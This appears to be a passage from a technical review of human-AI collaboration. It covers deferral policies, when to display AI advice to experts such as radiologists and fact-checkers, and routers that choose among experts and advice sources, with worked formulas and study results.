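The same issue arises when software such as ChestLink signs off the normal chest X-rays. Disease becomes more common among the X-rays left for radiologists, so a radiologist who expects the old rate may be too reluctant to diagnose it. Decisions archived before the software arrived would reflect those old expectations, even if the software displayed nothing on the remaining images.

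People's beliefs about the AI's scores also limit what a designer can gain by distorting them. Because people under-respond to the AI, exaggerating its confidence is predicted to raise accuracy, but only while they take the scores at face value. For example, if the display showed 100% whenever the true score was at least 75%, and people decided every case, predicted accuracy would be 74.7% as long as they believed the displayed scores. Once they learned what the scores really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest scores. A designer therefore cannot use a curve measured on calibrated scores to justify displaying uncalibrated ones.

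### Radiologists with AI predictions

In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The radiologists saw the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and recommended whether to treat or follow up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

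Some participants read the same cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, so the researchers could compare the same radiologist's accuracy on the same image with and without AI. The fact-checking experiment did not make this kind of comparison.

The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the participating radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. A policy that defers when the AI is uncertain would therefore send radiologists many of the cases in which its advice made their diagnoses worse. Clinical history did improve diagnoses, and the AI had no access to it, which is a reason to keep radiologists involved even if the AI reads images better.

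The researchers then compared three options for each abnormality at each level of AI confidence: the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. The 2023 version counted the radiologists' time as well as diagnostic quality. Most cases were best left either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, partly because radiologists took longer with AI predictions. A later version reaches the same conclusion. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the best design sends cases to humans or to AI, "but rarely to AI assisted humans", unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using the predictions.

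This conclusion supports routing cases by unaided accuracy, provided the system hides its predictions on deferred cases and radiologists then behave as they would without AI. It may not apply to every abnormality, because in the data Gao and colleagues used, the aided radiologist was the best single option when consultations carried no penalty.

The radiologists and the fact-checkers both under-responded to AI, but for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues report in their revised abstract from November 2025 that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own evidence, an error called correlation neglect. The fact-checkers mainly overrated their own evidence.

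A simple model makes the difference concrete. Convert each probability into odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1. The person's final odds are then

(AI's odds)^b × (odds from own evidence)^c.

If the two sources are independent and both answers are initially equally likely, the correct weights are b = 1 and c = 1. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues report weights of b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for the radiologists, and b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the fact-checkers.

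Suppose the AI gives a 90% probability of "yes", while the person's own evidence points to 20%. Combining them correctly gives 69%, so the answer should be "yes". The radiologists' weights give 35% and the fact-checkers' weights give 39%, so both groups would answer "no", the radiologists because they mostly disregard the AI and the fact-checkers because they trust their own evidence too much.

The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. This remains a hypothesis because it rests on only two experiments, which used different tasks. A developer can route cases using the accuracy measured at each score without knowing the cause. The cause matters more for training, since lessons on the AI's reliability would do little for people whose main problem is overconfidence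 in themselves.

### What changes with a better model

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the fact-checking experiment, but newer models have since overtaken it. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues added calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. They kept the human accuracy curve from the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.6 Sol's on 5,000 statements. They needed no new participants because V describes how people respond to a score, and the model determines only how often each score occurs.

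With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would defer 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over the AI alone fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. The average gain per deferred statement dropped from about 5 points to about 3, because most of the remaining deferrals had scores near the edges of the range, where people are barely better than the AI. A fee per deferral that was worth paying with GPT-4o might no longer be. If people decided every statement with the new model's score on display, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, worse than the AI alone.

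These calculations keep the deferral range at 0.33 to 0.69, which assumes that people would be as accurate at a given score from the new model as they were at the same score from GPT-4o. That may be optimistic. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so participants could often find evidence it lacked. A model with web search can find the same pages, and the statements it is still uncertain about may be ambiguous or hard to check. People might then be right less than 62% of the time at a score of 0.5.

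Errors in the labels add to this problem. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. As a model improves, such statements make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and sending them to a person does not fix the labels.

The method can therefore be reused with a new model, but the thresholds may not carry over. After replacing a model, a developer can recalibrate the new model's scores and recalculate the policy from the old curve. Before relying on that policy, they should display the new scores to a sample of users and check whether the users' accuracy on the uncertain cases still matches V.

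## Learning when to display advice from both kinds of record

The fact-checking method predicted aided accuracy well, but it underestimated how accurate people were without individual scores. A developer who has people's answers both with and without displayed advice does not have to infer one accuracy from the other. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of record to decide, case by case, whether to display the advice. A human answers every case, and the policy controls only whether the human sees the advice.

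### The value of displaying advice

Let r0(x) be the expert's risk on cases with features x when the system displays nothing, and r1(x) the risk when it displays the advice. Risk means average loss. If every error counts as a loss of 1, risk is the error rate, so r0 is 1 − H0 and r1 is 1 − H1. The value of displaying the advice is the reduction in risk:

VoI(x) = r0(x) − r1(x) = H1(x) − H0(x)

VoI, or "value of information", is a term from decision theory. It is never negative for a perfectly rational decision-maker, who can ignore unhelpful information, but it can be negative for real people because they sometimes follow bad advice. In the notation of the four shares, VoI is cα − bβ, but the method estimates it directly and does not need the two switching rates.

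A display policy d sets d(x) = 1 to display the advice and d(x) = 0 to withhold it. Its average risk is

R(d) = E[ (1 − d(x)) · r0(x) + d(x) · r1(x) ] = E[r0(x)] − E[ d(x) · VoI(x) ]

The first term on the right is the risk of never displaying advice, which does not depend on the policy. Each display lowers the risk by VoI(x), so the best policy displays the advice wherever VoI is positive.

Sometimes advice is costly, for example because it requires an invasive test, and the system can display it on at most a share B of cases. The best policy then starts with the cases where the value is highest and works down until the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. Giacchetta and colleagues express this as a threshold:

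display if VoI(x) ≥ λ, where λ = max(0, q)

Here q is the level of VoI that only a share B of cases exceed. Suppose the budget is 30%. If advice helps on half of all cases, the system displays it on the 30% where it helps most. If advice helps on only 20%, the system displays it on those cases and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

### Displaying a score only when it beats the person's own estimate

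In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each one was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. After each estimate, a policy revealed an algorithm's risk score only if it predicted that the score was more accurate than the participant's estimate.

The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from 250 people who had worked without the algorithm. They then tested it with 1,096 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, who each assessed 50 defendants. The table gives average accuracy, measured as 1 minus the squared error.

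| When participants saw the risk score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| On a random subset of cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the policy predicted it was more accurate | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 |

The learned policy correctly predicted which estimate was more accurate 74.1% of the time, and it beat always displaying the advice. The last row uses the true outcomes, which no working system has, and indicates how much a better policy could gain. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with the learned policy, but those people did better than the algorithm when the researchers used plain error instead of squared error.

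The policy also changed the kind of errors people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, participants with the learned policy missed 51.4% of the defendants who went on to violate their release terms, compared with 41.8% for those who always saw the score. Their false alarm rate was 22.9%, compared with 38.0%. A court that cared more about missed violations than false alarms might prefer constant display.

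This test compares the model with the unaided person, as a standard deferral rule does, so unaided records are enough to train it. It suits the task because the outcome was yes or no and people answered with a probability. If the model's score is closer to the outcome than the person's estimate is, the person reduces their error by moving any part of the way towards the score.

How people respond to advice also matters when the policy can't reliably predict which of the two is right. For yes-or-no answers, Noti and Chen's test amounts to displaying the prediction when c is larger than b. The value rule displays it when cα is larger than bβ. At the pooled switching rates from Berger and colleagues, advice helps until b/c reaches 1.7, so Noti and Chen's test would withhold useful advice when b/c is between 1 and 1.7. If people adopted wrong predictions more often than correct ones, the test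 would display some harmful advice.

Noti and Chen's policy has the advantage of using the person's own initial answer to each case, but collecting those answers takes time. The policy of Giacchetta and colleagues is applied before the person answers.

### Why the estimates describe an average expert

Calculating VoI for one person on one case would require two answers, one with the advice and one without. Once a radiologist has seen the AI's prediction, nobody can observe what they would have concluded at that moment without it. Asking for an answer before showing the prediction is not quite the same, because the radiologist has then committed to an opinion. Repeating the case weeks later, as Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists do, comes closer, but the second reading is still on a different day, and the radiologist has already seen the image.

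Giacchetta and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each case to at least two people, one with the advice and one without, and learning from the difference in error rates. This difference measures the average value of displaying advice across the group. If advice raises accuracy by 10 points for half of the experts and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, the average is zero and gives no basis for displaying the advice to anyone.

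A system can instead learn about each person as they work. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Modiste, a tool that estimates a person's error rate on similar earlier cases under each form of support. It chooses the form with the lowest estimate, giving some preference to forms it has rarely tried, and updates the estimates after every answer.

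The researchers tested Modiste on an image task, corrupting some images so that each form of support worked for some animals but not others. Its better version produced fewer errors than every policy that treated all users alike, but the test had only five people per policy and counted only the last ten images each person saw. On exam questions, Modiste did no better than always showing people a language model's answer, because most of them did better with it on nearly every topic. Personal policies therefore seem most useful when different people need help with different cases. Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which is rarely available in medicine.

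### Five assumptions about the records

The difference in error rates between the two groups equals VoI(x) only if five assumptions hold.

Whether people had advice must be effectively random among cases with the same features x. This assumption is called unconfoundedness. Suppose radiologists can choose when to open the AI's prediction, and tend to do so when something in the patient's history worries them. If x does not include the history, the aided records will contain more of the difficult cases, and the advice will look less helpful than it is.

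Every kind of case must also appear in both sets of records, a condition known as overlap. If a deferral system displayed its prediction on every uncertain case and on no others, its logs would not meet this condition, because they would contain no unaided answers to those cases and no aided answers to the rest.

The consistency assumption requires that people in the records saw the same display as people who use the system. The user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues may have violated this assumption. When their policy withheld advice, participants read that the AI system had determined that assistance "is not required" for that item. The people in the unaided records had seen no such message. The message could make people think the item is easy, and Jabbour and colleagues found signs that a deferral notice can change clinicians' errors.

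A further assumption is that a person's answer depends only on what they see on that case, not on advice they saw on earlier cases. Noti and Chen found evidence that this can fail. Among participants who saw the score on a random subset of cases, those who saw it less often moved further towards it (a correlation of −0.29). Part of this may reflect differences between participants, because the system skipped cases where the person's estimate already matched the score, so people whose estimates matched more often received less advice.

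The other sign was that, with the learned policy, 62.5% of the estimates participants made before seeing any advice on the case were at least as accurate as the algorithm's score, compared with 52.5% among people who never saw the score. Experience with advice on some cases can therefore change the answers people give without it on others. Aided records from people who saw advice on every case may not describe people who see it on a third of cases.

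Finally, the people in both groups must come from the same population as the system's future users, a condition called exchangeability. If consultants supplied the unaided answers and trainees supplied the aided ones, the difference in their skill would look like an effect of the advice. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable but does not make them representative of future users.

### Estimating errors class by class

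If the assumptions hold, a developer can fit one model of human error to the unaided records and another to the aided records, then subtract. Giacchetta and colleagues break each error rate down by the true class of the case:

r_D(x) = Σ_y P(Y = y | x) · P(A_D ≠ y | x, Y = y)

D is 0 without advice and 1 with it, and A_D is the person's answer. The sum is over the possible true classes y. The first factor is the probability that the case belongs to class y, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. The second is the probability that people get such a case wrong when its true class is y. To estimate these error rates, the researchers train one network for answers given without advice and another for answers given with it, each with one output per class.

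In an invented example, people without advice miss 30% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. With advice, they miss 15% and wrongly flag 25%. For simplicity, these rates are the same for every email.

| Probability that the email is fraudulent | Error rate without advice | Error rate with advice | Value of displaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 18% | +6 points |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | −9 points |

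The system should display the advice on the first email and withhold it on the second. Advice affects the two classes in opposite ways, and a model that predicts only whether the person will be wrong has to learn this indirectly.

In simulated yes-or-no data, the class-by-class method reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 83% for a simpler method that fitted a single overall error rate for each regime. Its advantage was less clear on real data, where the simpler method did slightly better on emails at large budgets and on images at small ones. A third method, which used one model for both regimes, performed worst on emails because it estimated that advice would help on almost all of them and so almost never withheld advice.

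### What estimation errors can cost

The learned policy uses an estimate of VoI, so it will sometimes display advice that does harm or withhold advice that would help. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on its regret, meaning how much higher its average risk is than that of the best possible policy:

R(learned) − R(best) ≤ √(B1 + B2) · ε

B1 and B2 are the shares of cases on which the best policy and the learned policy display advice, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the estimated VoI. If ε is 0.10 and both policies display advice on 30% of cases, the learned policy is at most about 8 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Only cases that the two policies treat differently contribute to the regret.

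A separate limit compares the learned policy with never displaying advice:

R(learned) − R(never) ≤ √B2 · ε − λ · B2

With the same numbers and a threshold λ of zero, the limit is about 5.5 points. The learned policy can therefore do worse than displaying nothing if it overestimates the value of advice on enough of the cases it selects. A higher threshold helps because the system then displays advice only when it looks clearly useful. With a threshold of 5 points, the formula rules out any loss only if ε is below about 0.027.

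These are worst-case limits, and a developer cannot calculate them for a real system because ε depends on the true VoI. They are useful in practice for showing that better estimates, fewer displays and a safety margin above zero reduce the risk.

### Results on recorded answers

Giacchetta and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets by replaying recorded answers. They used the aided answer wherever the policy displayed advice and the unaided answer elsewhere.

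The first dataset contains 1,000 emails, each legitimate or fraudulent. Bogani, Debole and colleagues collected people's answers for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). They randomly assigned 300 people to judge 20 emails each, either alone or with a model's predicted label.

The other dataset contains 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories. The advice was a list of likely categories, built to include the right one about 95% of the time, and two thirds of the lists named only one category. The unaided answers came from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues and the aided answers from a separate one by Straitouri and Rodriguez, so exchangeability is less certain. To check it, Giacchetta and colleagues looked at trials in which the list contained all 16 categories and so gave no help. People were right 77.1% of the time on those trials, and people who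 saw the same images without a list were right 76.5% of the time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two groups had similar ability.

| | Emails | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Never display advice | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Always display advice | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Learned policy at its best budget | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On emails, the learned policy did best with a budget of 30%. With budgets of 70% or more, it did slightly worse than never displaying advice, as the theory allows. On images, where advice usually helped, it did best with a budget of 90%.

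The email differences are small for a test set of 200. The drop from 0.79 to 0.76 amounts to about six emails, and its standard error is about 4 points by a rough calculation. The confidence intervals in the paper reflect only variation between training runs, not the choice of emails or people. The researchers also tried nine budgets on the same test set, which makes the best one look better than it is.

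Bogani and colleagues found the opposite average effect in a larger experiment with 30 emails from the same collection, where displaying the predicted label raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. Those emails were chosen deliberately and included many difficult ones, so both results can be right, but it remains unclear whether displaying the label hurts accuracy on emails in general. The image result is firmer, since always displaying advice raised accuracy by about 8 points. The learned policy improved on constant display by only about one image in a test set of 241.

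A policy also has less to gain when the advice contains little information. The researchers repeated the image test with lists built to include the right category 99% of the time. Almost a third of these lists contained all 16 categories. Always displaying the lists raised accuracy by only about 3 points, and no policy clearly beat doing so.

### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

A simpler policy displays advice on the cases where a model is least certain of the answer. On emails, its accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and never exceeded that of people working alone. On images, it matched the learned policy only at budgets of 80% or more, when both displayed advice on most cases.

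Uncertainty measures how difficult a case is for the model. Advice helps when people often get that kind of case wrong, the advice is often right, and people follow it. If the policy uses the uncertainty of the model giving the advice, it displays that model's predictions where they are less likely to be right. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had this problem with uncertain predictions. An uncertainty score is also never negative, so it can't tell the system to withhold harmful advice, and the policy always uses its whole budget.

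### Who should choose when advice appears

Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two user studies with new participants, 272 for emails and 273 for images. Each person classified 20 items. In one group, the learned policy determined when to display advice, and in the other, participants requested it themselves. The budget was either 6 or 14 of the 20 items, although on emails the policy used only 5 or 9.

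On images, people were right 80% of the time with the learned policy and 77% when they chose for themselves, a significant difference. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, and the difference was not significant. Neither study had a group that never saw advice or one that always saw it, so the evidence that the policy beats never or always showing advice comes only from the recorded answers.

The policy may have done better on images because it displayed advice more often, so its advantage does not show that it chose better cases. With the larger budget, it displayed advice on 14 images, while people requested it on only 6 on average, and advice on images usually helped. People had a reason to limit their requests, which counted against them if they tied for a bonus.

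People and the policy also chose different items. On images, the policy would have displayed advice on 40% of the items people asked about with the small budget and 87% with the large one. If people had asked at random, the overlap would have been 30% and 70%. On emails the overlap was 31% and 56%, compared with 25% and 45% by chance.

People were less willing to follow advice they had not asked for, at least on emails. On emails the policy would select, their answers matched the displayed label 85% of the time when the policy displayed it unrequested and 96% of the time when they had requested it. On images the rates were 91% and 93%, which was not a significant difference. Participants in the email study also reported less trust in the system when the policy controlled when advice appeared.

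Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value things more when they have chosen them. Another possible explanation is that people ask for help when they are unsure, and are then more likely to accept an answer. In either case, aided accuracy measured with automatic display may not apply to a system that lets experts request advice. These adherence figures, like others, are not switching rates.

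One benefit of the policy in the email study was that people's confidence better indicated whether they were right. On a seven-point scale, their confidence was 0.71 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with a difference of 0.43 points for people who chose for themselves.

### Adding the option of automation

Requiring a human answer on every case can reduce accuracy. The model that supplied the email labels was right on 92.3% of the 1,000 emails, while people reached 81% under the best display policy, about 2 points more than they did unaided. Letting the model answer every email would have added about 11 more points.

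A system that can also automate needs an estimate of model accuracy, M(x), to apply the three-way rule described earlier. Estimating M(x) requires the model's answers and true labels but no further human records. The class-by-class method already estimates the probability of each true class, and its probability for the class the model predicts is an estimate of M(x), provided the probabilities are calibrated.

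Automation requires more accurate estimates of human risk, however. A display policy uses only the difference between r0 and r1, so if both are 5 points too high, the errors cancel and the policy still displays advice on the right cases. A system that can also automate compares r0 and r1 with the model's risk, so the same errors would make it automate cases that people should answer.

Costs enter differently too. The fee f for consulting an expert applies whether or not the expert sees advice, while a display budget affects only the aided option. The system should therefore choose the largest of

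M(x), H0(x) − f and H1(x) − f − λ.

Here λ is the threshold from the display rule, which now acts as a penalty for each display. The developer has to recalculate it because automation removes some of the cases that could have used the budget. Automation also changes the mix of cases people receive and how often they see advice, so both sets of records may become less representative.

Giacchetta and colleagues roughly estimated what automation could add by taking the group in which the policy controlled the display and replacing people's answers with the model's wherever advice had been displayed. Accuracy rose from 82% to 85% on emails and from 80% to 82% on images, though the gain on images was not quite significant. The policy had selected those cases because advice seemed likely to help people, not because the model was likely to outperform them, and people still answered 11 or 15 of the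 20 emails themselves. A policy designed for automation could therefore raise accuracy more.

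## Training one router over experts and the advice they receive

The three-way rule covers one expert and one kind of advice. With several of each, the options form a table with a row for each expert and a column for each kind of advice, including "no advice". In *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a single router to choose one cell of this table. Standard learning to defer is the special case where "no advice" is the only column.

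### Choosing the cheapest pair

Each cell is a pair, made up of an expert j and an advice source k. Its cost on cases with features x is

cost(j, k) = error rate of expert j with source k + f_j + g_k

where f_j is the fee for consulting the expert and g_k is the price of the advice, which is zero for "no advice". The router has to choose from x alone, because the system obtains the advice only after choosing the pair. The best rule has two steps:

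1. For each expert, find the source with the lowest cost.
2. Choose the expert whose lowest cost is smallest.

For a given expert, a source is worth buying only if it lowers the error rate by more than its price.

Montreuil and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bank that screens card payments for fraud. The bank has two prediction models, one specialising in transactions and the other in account security, and it can request the account's recent history or a report on the customer's device. The costs below are invented, and requesting either source adds 0.02 to the cost.

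| | No advice | Account history | Device report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction model | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Account-security model | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Standard deferral compares only the first column, so it picks the transaction model at a cost of 0.20. Then choosing the best advice for that model would lower the cost to 0.17. The best pair is the account-security model with the device report, at 0.13, although that model is the worse of the two without advice.

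A similar reversal appeared in an experiment from an earlier version of the paper. Three language models judged claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, with or without retrieved evidence. Without evidence, all three were close to chance. The DeBERTa classifier was right 33.2% of the time, and two Qwen3 models were each right 33.5% of the time. With one retrieved passage, DeBERTa reached 42.9%. The larger Qwen3 model peaked at 41.1% with five passages, and the smaller one never exceeded 36.3%.

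If the router knows the true losses, adding advice sources cannot make its best choice worse, because it can still choose to give no advice. Advice is useful only if an expert who receives it beats the best existing option, so improving a weak expert doesn't help if the router would still choose someone else.

### Why multiplying two losses can pick the wrong expert

A developer might train separate scores for choosing the expert and choosing the advice, because these look like separate decisions. With two experts and one advice source, one score picks the expert, and each expert has another score that determines whether to obtain the advice. This gives four pairs of expert and advice decision. For each pair, the training loss multiplies a smooth routing loss by a smooth advice loss and weights the product by the pair's cost, then adds up the results.

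Montreuil and colleagues prove that this loss can lead to the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Their example has these costs:

| | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The right choice is expert 1 without advice. But once training has found the best advice scores, the router compares the experts by a single number for each row. For a row with costs u and v, and the usual logistic loss, that number is

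F(u, v) = (u + v) log(u + v) − u log u − v log v.

This gives 0.325 for expert 1 and 0.277 for expert 2. The router sends the case to the expert with the smaller number, expert 2, and so incurs 0.20 instead of 0.10.

The advice scores in this example are correct, since the system would use them to give expert 1 no advice. The routing is wrong because F increases with both costs in the row, including expert 1's cost with advice, 0.90, which the system would never incur. If that cost were below about 0.54, the router would choose correctly.

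Other smooth losses of this kind have the same problem. Montreuil and colleagues show that a continuous summary of each row is guaranteed to rank the experts correctly only if it depends solely on the row's lowest cost.

Displaying a model's predictions could produce a row like expert 1's. A radiologist who reads very well alone but often adopts the model's errors has a low loss without the display and a high loss with it. A router trained on the multiplied loss might instead send cases to a mediocre radiologist whom the display hardly affects.

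### Why scoring every pair can be noisy

The router can avoid this error by scoring every pair and comparing all the scores at once. The network has one output per pair, and a softmax turns these outputs into shares. The loss on a single record is

−Σ (C − cost of the pair) · log(share of the pair)

where the sum runs over all pairs and C is a fixed number at least as large as any possible cost. This works like the Mozannar–Sontag surrogate, with a label for each pair. With enough data, each pair's share becomes proportional to C minus its average cost, so the cheapest pair gets the largest share. In the example above, with C = 1, the shares are 0.35 and 0.04 for expert 1 and 0.31 for each of expert 2's options, so the router chooses correctly. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent.

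But the loss needs the cost of every pair on every training record, and records with advice are usually scarce. Suppose a random share ρ of the records includes the outcome with advice. The developer can multiply the terms from those records by 1/ρ to make up for the missing ones. The resulting estimate of a pair's cost is right on average, but its variance is given by

n · Var(estimated cost) = Var(Z)/ρ + (1/ρ − 1)(C − average cost)².

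Here n is the number of records, and Z is 1 if the pair gets a record wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The term with Var(Z) is the ordinary uncertainty from observing the pair on only a share ρ of the records. The other term arises because the number of records with advice varies by chance while the multiplier 1/ρ stays fixed. If a developer expects 100 such records out of 1,000 and gets 110, the 110 count as 1,100 in the calculation. This adds noise even if the pair is right every time.

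For example, suppose a pair is wrong 20% of the time, there are no fees, C is 1.1, and 100 of 1,000 records include advice. The estimated error rate has a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. Ordinary sampling uncertainty from those 100 records would alone give 4.0 points, and having advice on all 1,000 would reduce that to 1.3. An error of 9 points could easily reverse a comparison between two experts.

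The developer can remove much of this noise by averaging the outcomes on the records that have advice, dividing by their actual number. This lowers the standard deviation to about 4.0 points, but the average still leaves out the 900 records without advice.

### Using a reference expert's successes and failures

Montreuil and colleagues propose a training method that also uses the records without advice. The developer chooses as the reference one unaided expert whose answer appears on every record. For every other pair, the network learns two error rates, one for cases the reference gets right and one for cases it gets wrong. It also learns how often the reference is wrong.

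Let w be the probability that the reference is wrong on a case with features x. Let u0 be the other pair's error rate when the reference is right, and u1 its error rate when the reference is wrong. The pair's overall error rate is then

(1 − w) · u0 + w · u1.

In the paper's example, the reference is wrong 20% of the time. The other pair is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, so its error rate is 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(0.6) = 0.2. The router adds the fees and picks the pair with the lowest total. The formula averages over the cases where the reference is right and where it is wrong, so the router can choose without information about which applies to the new case.

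Only u0 and u1 have to be estimated from the scarce records with advice, while w can be estimated from every labelled record. Suppose the records with advice include too many difficult cases, and the reference is wrong on 30% of them. A plain average over these records would put the pair's error rate at 0.7(0.1) + 0.3(0.6) = 0.25. The new method instead uses the reference's error rate on the full set of records, which is 20%, and gets 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(0.6) = 0.20. Pollsters make a similar correction when they reweight a sample to match the population's known mix of ages.

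The reference helps more when its success better predicts the other pair's. With the numbers above and advice on 100 of 1,000 records, most of the improvement comes from using the plain average, which reduces the standard deviation from the original 9.4 points to about 4.0. Adding the reference reduces it further to about 3.5.

In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, the reference's errors strongly predicted those of the other pair, which was wrong on 10% of the cases the reference got right and 90% of those it got wrong. A quarter of the records included advice. With 8,192 records, the variance multiplied by n was 2.07 for the weighted estimate, 0.99 for the plain average and 0.52 for the new method. When the other pair was wrong half the time regardless of the reference, the values for the plain average and the new method were both 1.00.

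If every record includes advice, the method can still help by pooling its estimates of the rates u0 and u1 across kinds of case. But pooling introduces bias if the rates differ between kinds. If the developer estimates them separately for each kind, the result is the same as the ordinary average.

The method is consistent if every record has a known, positive chance of including each source and that chance does not depend on the outcome. These conditions resemble the overlap and unconfoundedness conditions for display policies.

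### Experiments with models as experts

All the experts in the paper's experiments were prediction models. For FEVER, they were the two Qwen3 models and DeBERTa, which classified each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The four paid sources supplied one, three or five retrieved passages, or five passages found with a reworded query. The router trained on 11,250 claims using only the text of each claim.

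The other task, called Sensitive, used records of online payments, half of them fraudulent. The experts were a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. Each received only part of the payment record, and the paid sources revealed progressively more about the customer's contact details, payment profile, device and identity. The router was trained on 8,000 payments.

The table gives the average loss, which is the error rate plus all fees, when every training record included every source.

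| Task and price of advice | Reference method | Scoring all pairs | Standard deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, free | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.627 |
| FEVER, ten times the base price | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Sensitive, free | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.273 |
| Sensitive, base price | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.273 |

When advice was free, most of the gain came from having the option to get it, and much less came from the choice of training method. On Sensitive at the base price, the router that scored all pairs did slightly worse than standard deferral, even though it could have chosen the same experts without advice. The theoretical guarantee applies to the best possible choice, which a trained router may not make.

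The router trained with the reference method bought less advice as the price rose. On Sensitive, it bought advice for 36% of payments at a fifth of the base price, 8% at the base price and almost none at twice the base price. At four and five times the base price it bought none, yet its loss was still lower than that of standard deferral (0.266 compared with 0.273). Advice cannot explain that part of its advantage, which may come from better error estimates or from how the researchers chose which trained version to report. They chose versions using the same data on which they measured the losses, so differences of less than a point deserve caution.

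A further experiment tested how to allocate requests when advice is scarce. With a budget of 8,000 source requests on Sensitive, the researchers obtained either all four sources for 2,000 payments or one source for each of 8,000 payments. With the reference method, spreading the requests gave a loss of 0.256, compared with 0.263 for concentrating them. On FEVER, with a budget of about 11,250 requests, the loss was 0.601 for spreading and 0.627 for concentrating, and spreading did better in all eight training runs.

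Spreading the requests also used four times as many true labels and unaided answers. This suits a developer who already has a large labelled archive and pays mainly for answers given with advice. The comparison would be less even if each label required a biopsy or years of follow-up.

The reference method did not always give the lower loss. With only 1,404 requests on FEVER, its loss was 0.674 with spread requests, while scoring all pairs on complete records gave 0.651. The researchers did not try scoring all pairs with spread requests on either task, so only the simulation directly tests how much noise the reference removes.

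### When the expert is a person

A developer can run a model on a record without advice and then with each source of advice, without the earlier runs affecting the later ones, but people can remember records they have already seen. *Bringing light to the reading room*, which tested neuroradiologists under different lighting, cites a 2011 study that found clear recognition of radiology images shown again after a short period. Its own readers waited more than six months before seeing the same scans again. Many studies of AI assistance allow less time. A review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found gaps of one week to six months between readings, and in four studies readers revised their first answers immediately after seeing the AI's output.

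Collecting an expert's unaided and advised answers in one sitting changes the advised answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output with the image, and the other had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers.

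People who are confident in their first answer may be especially unlikely to switch to the AI's. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

A person's accuracy, with or without advice, can also change with experience of the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish two such changes. "Habituation" is the difference between people who have had advice on every case so far and people receiving it for the first time. The "skilling effect" is the difference, on a case without advice, between people who have had advice until then and people who have never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials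 they reviewed examined such changes. If these changes are large, accuracy without advice should be measured in people who normally work with the system, and an archive from before its introduction cannot provide that measurement.

Advised records also take more work to collect when the experts are people. In the experiments, the researchers could pass each source they obtained to all three models and collect three outcomes. With three radiologists, the same data would require three more readings for each source.

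### A reference that does not require two answers from one person

The reference method does not need the same person to answer twice, because the formula for combining u0 and u1 holds for any reference whose success or failure appears on every record. The reference could be an archived answer from a different radiologist, much as Giacchetta and colleagues compare people with and without advice on the same cases. Two radiologists' errors would probably be less correlated than one radiologist's errors with and without advice, so the benefit would be smaller.

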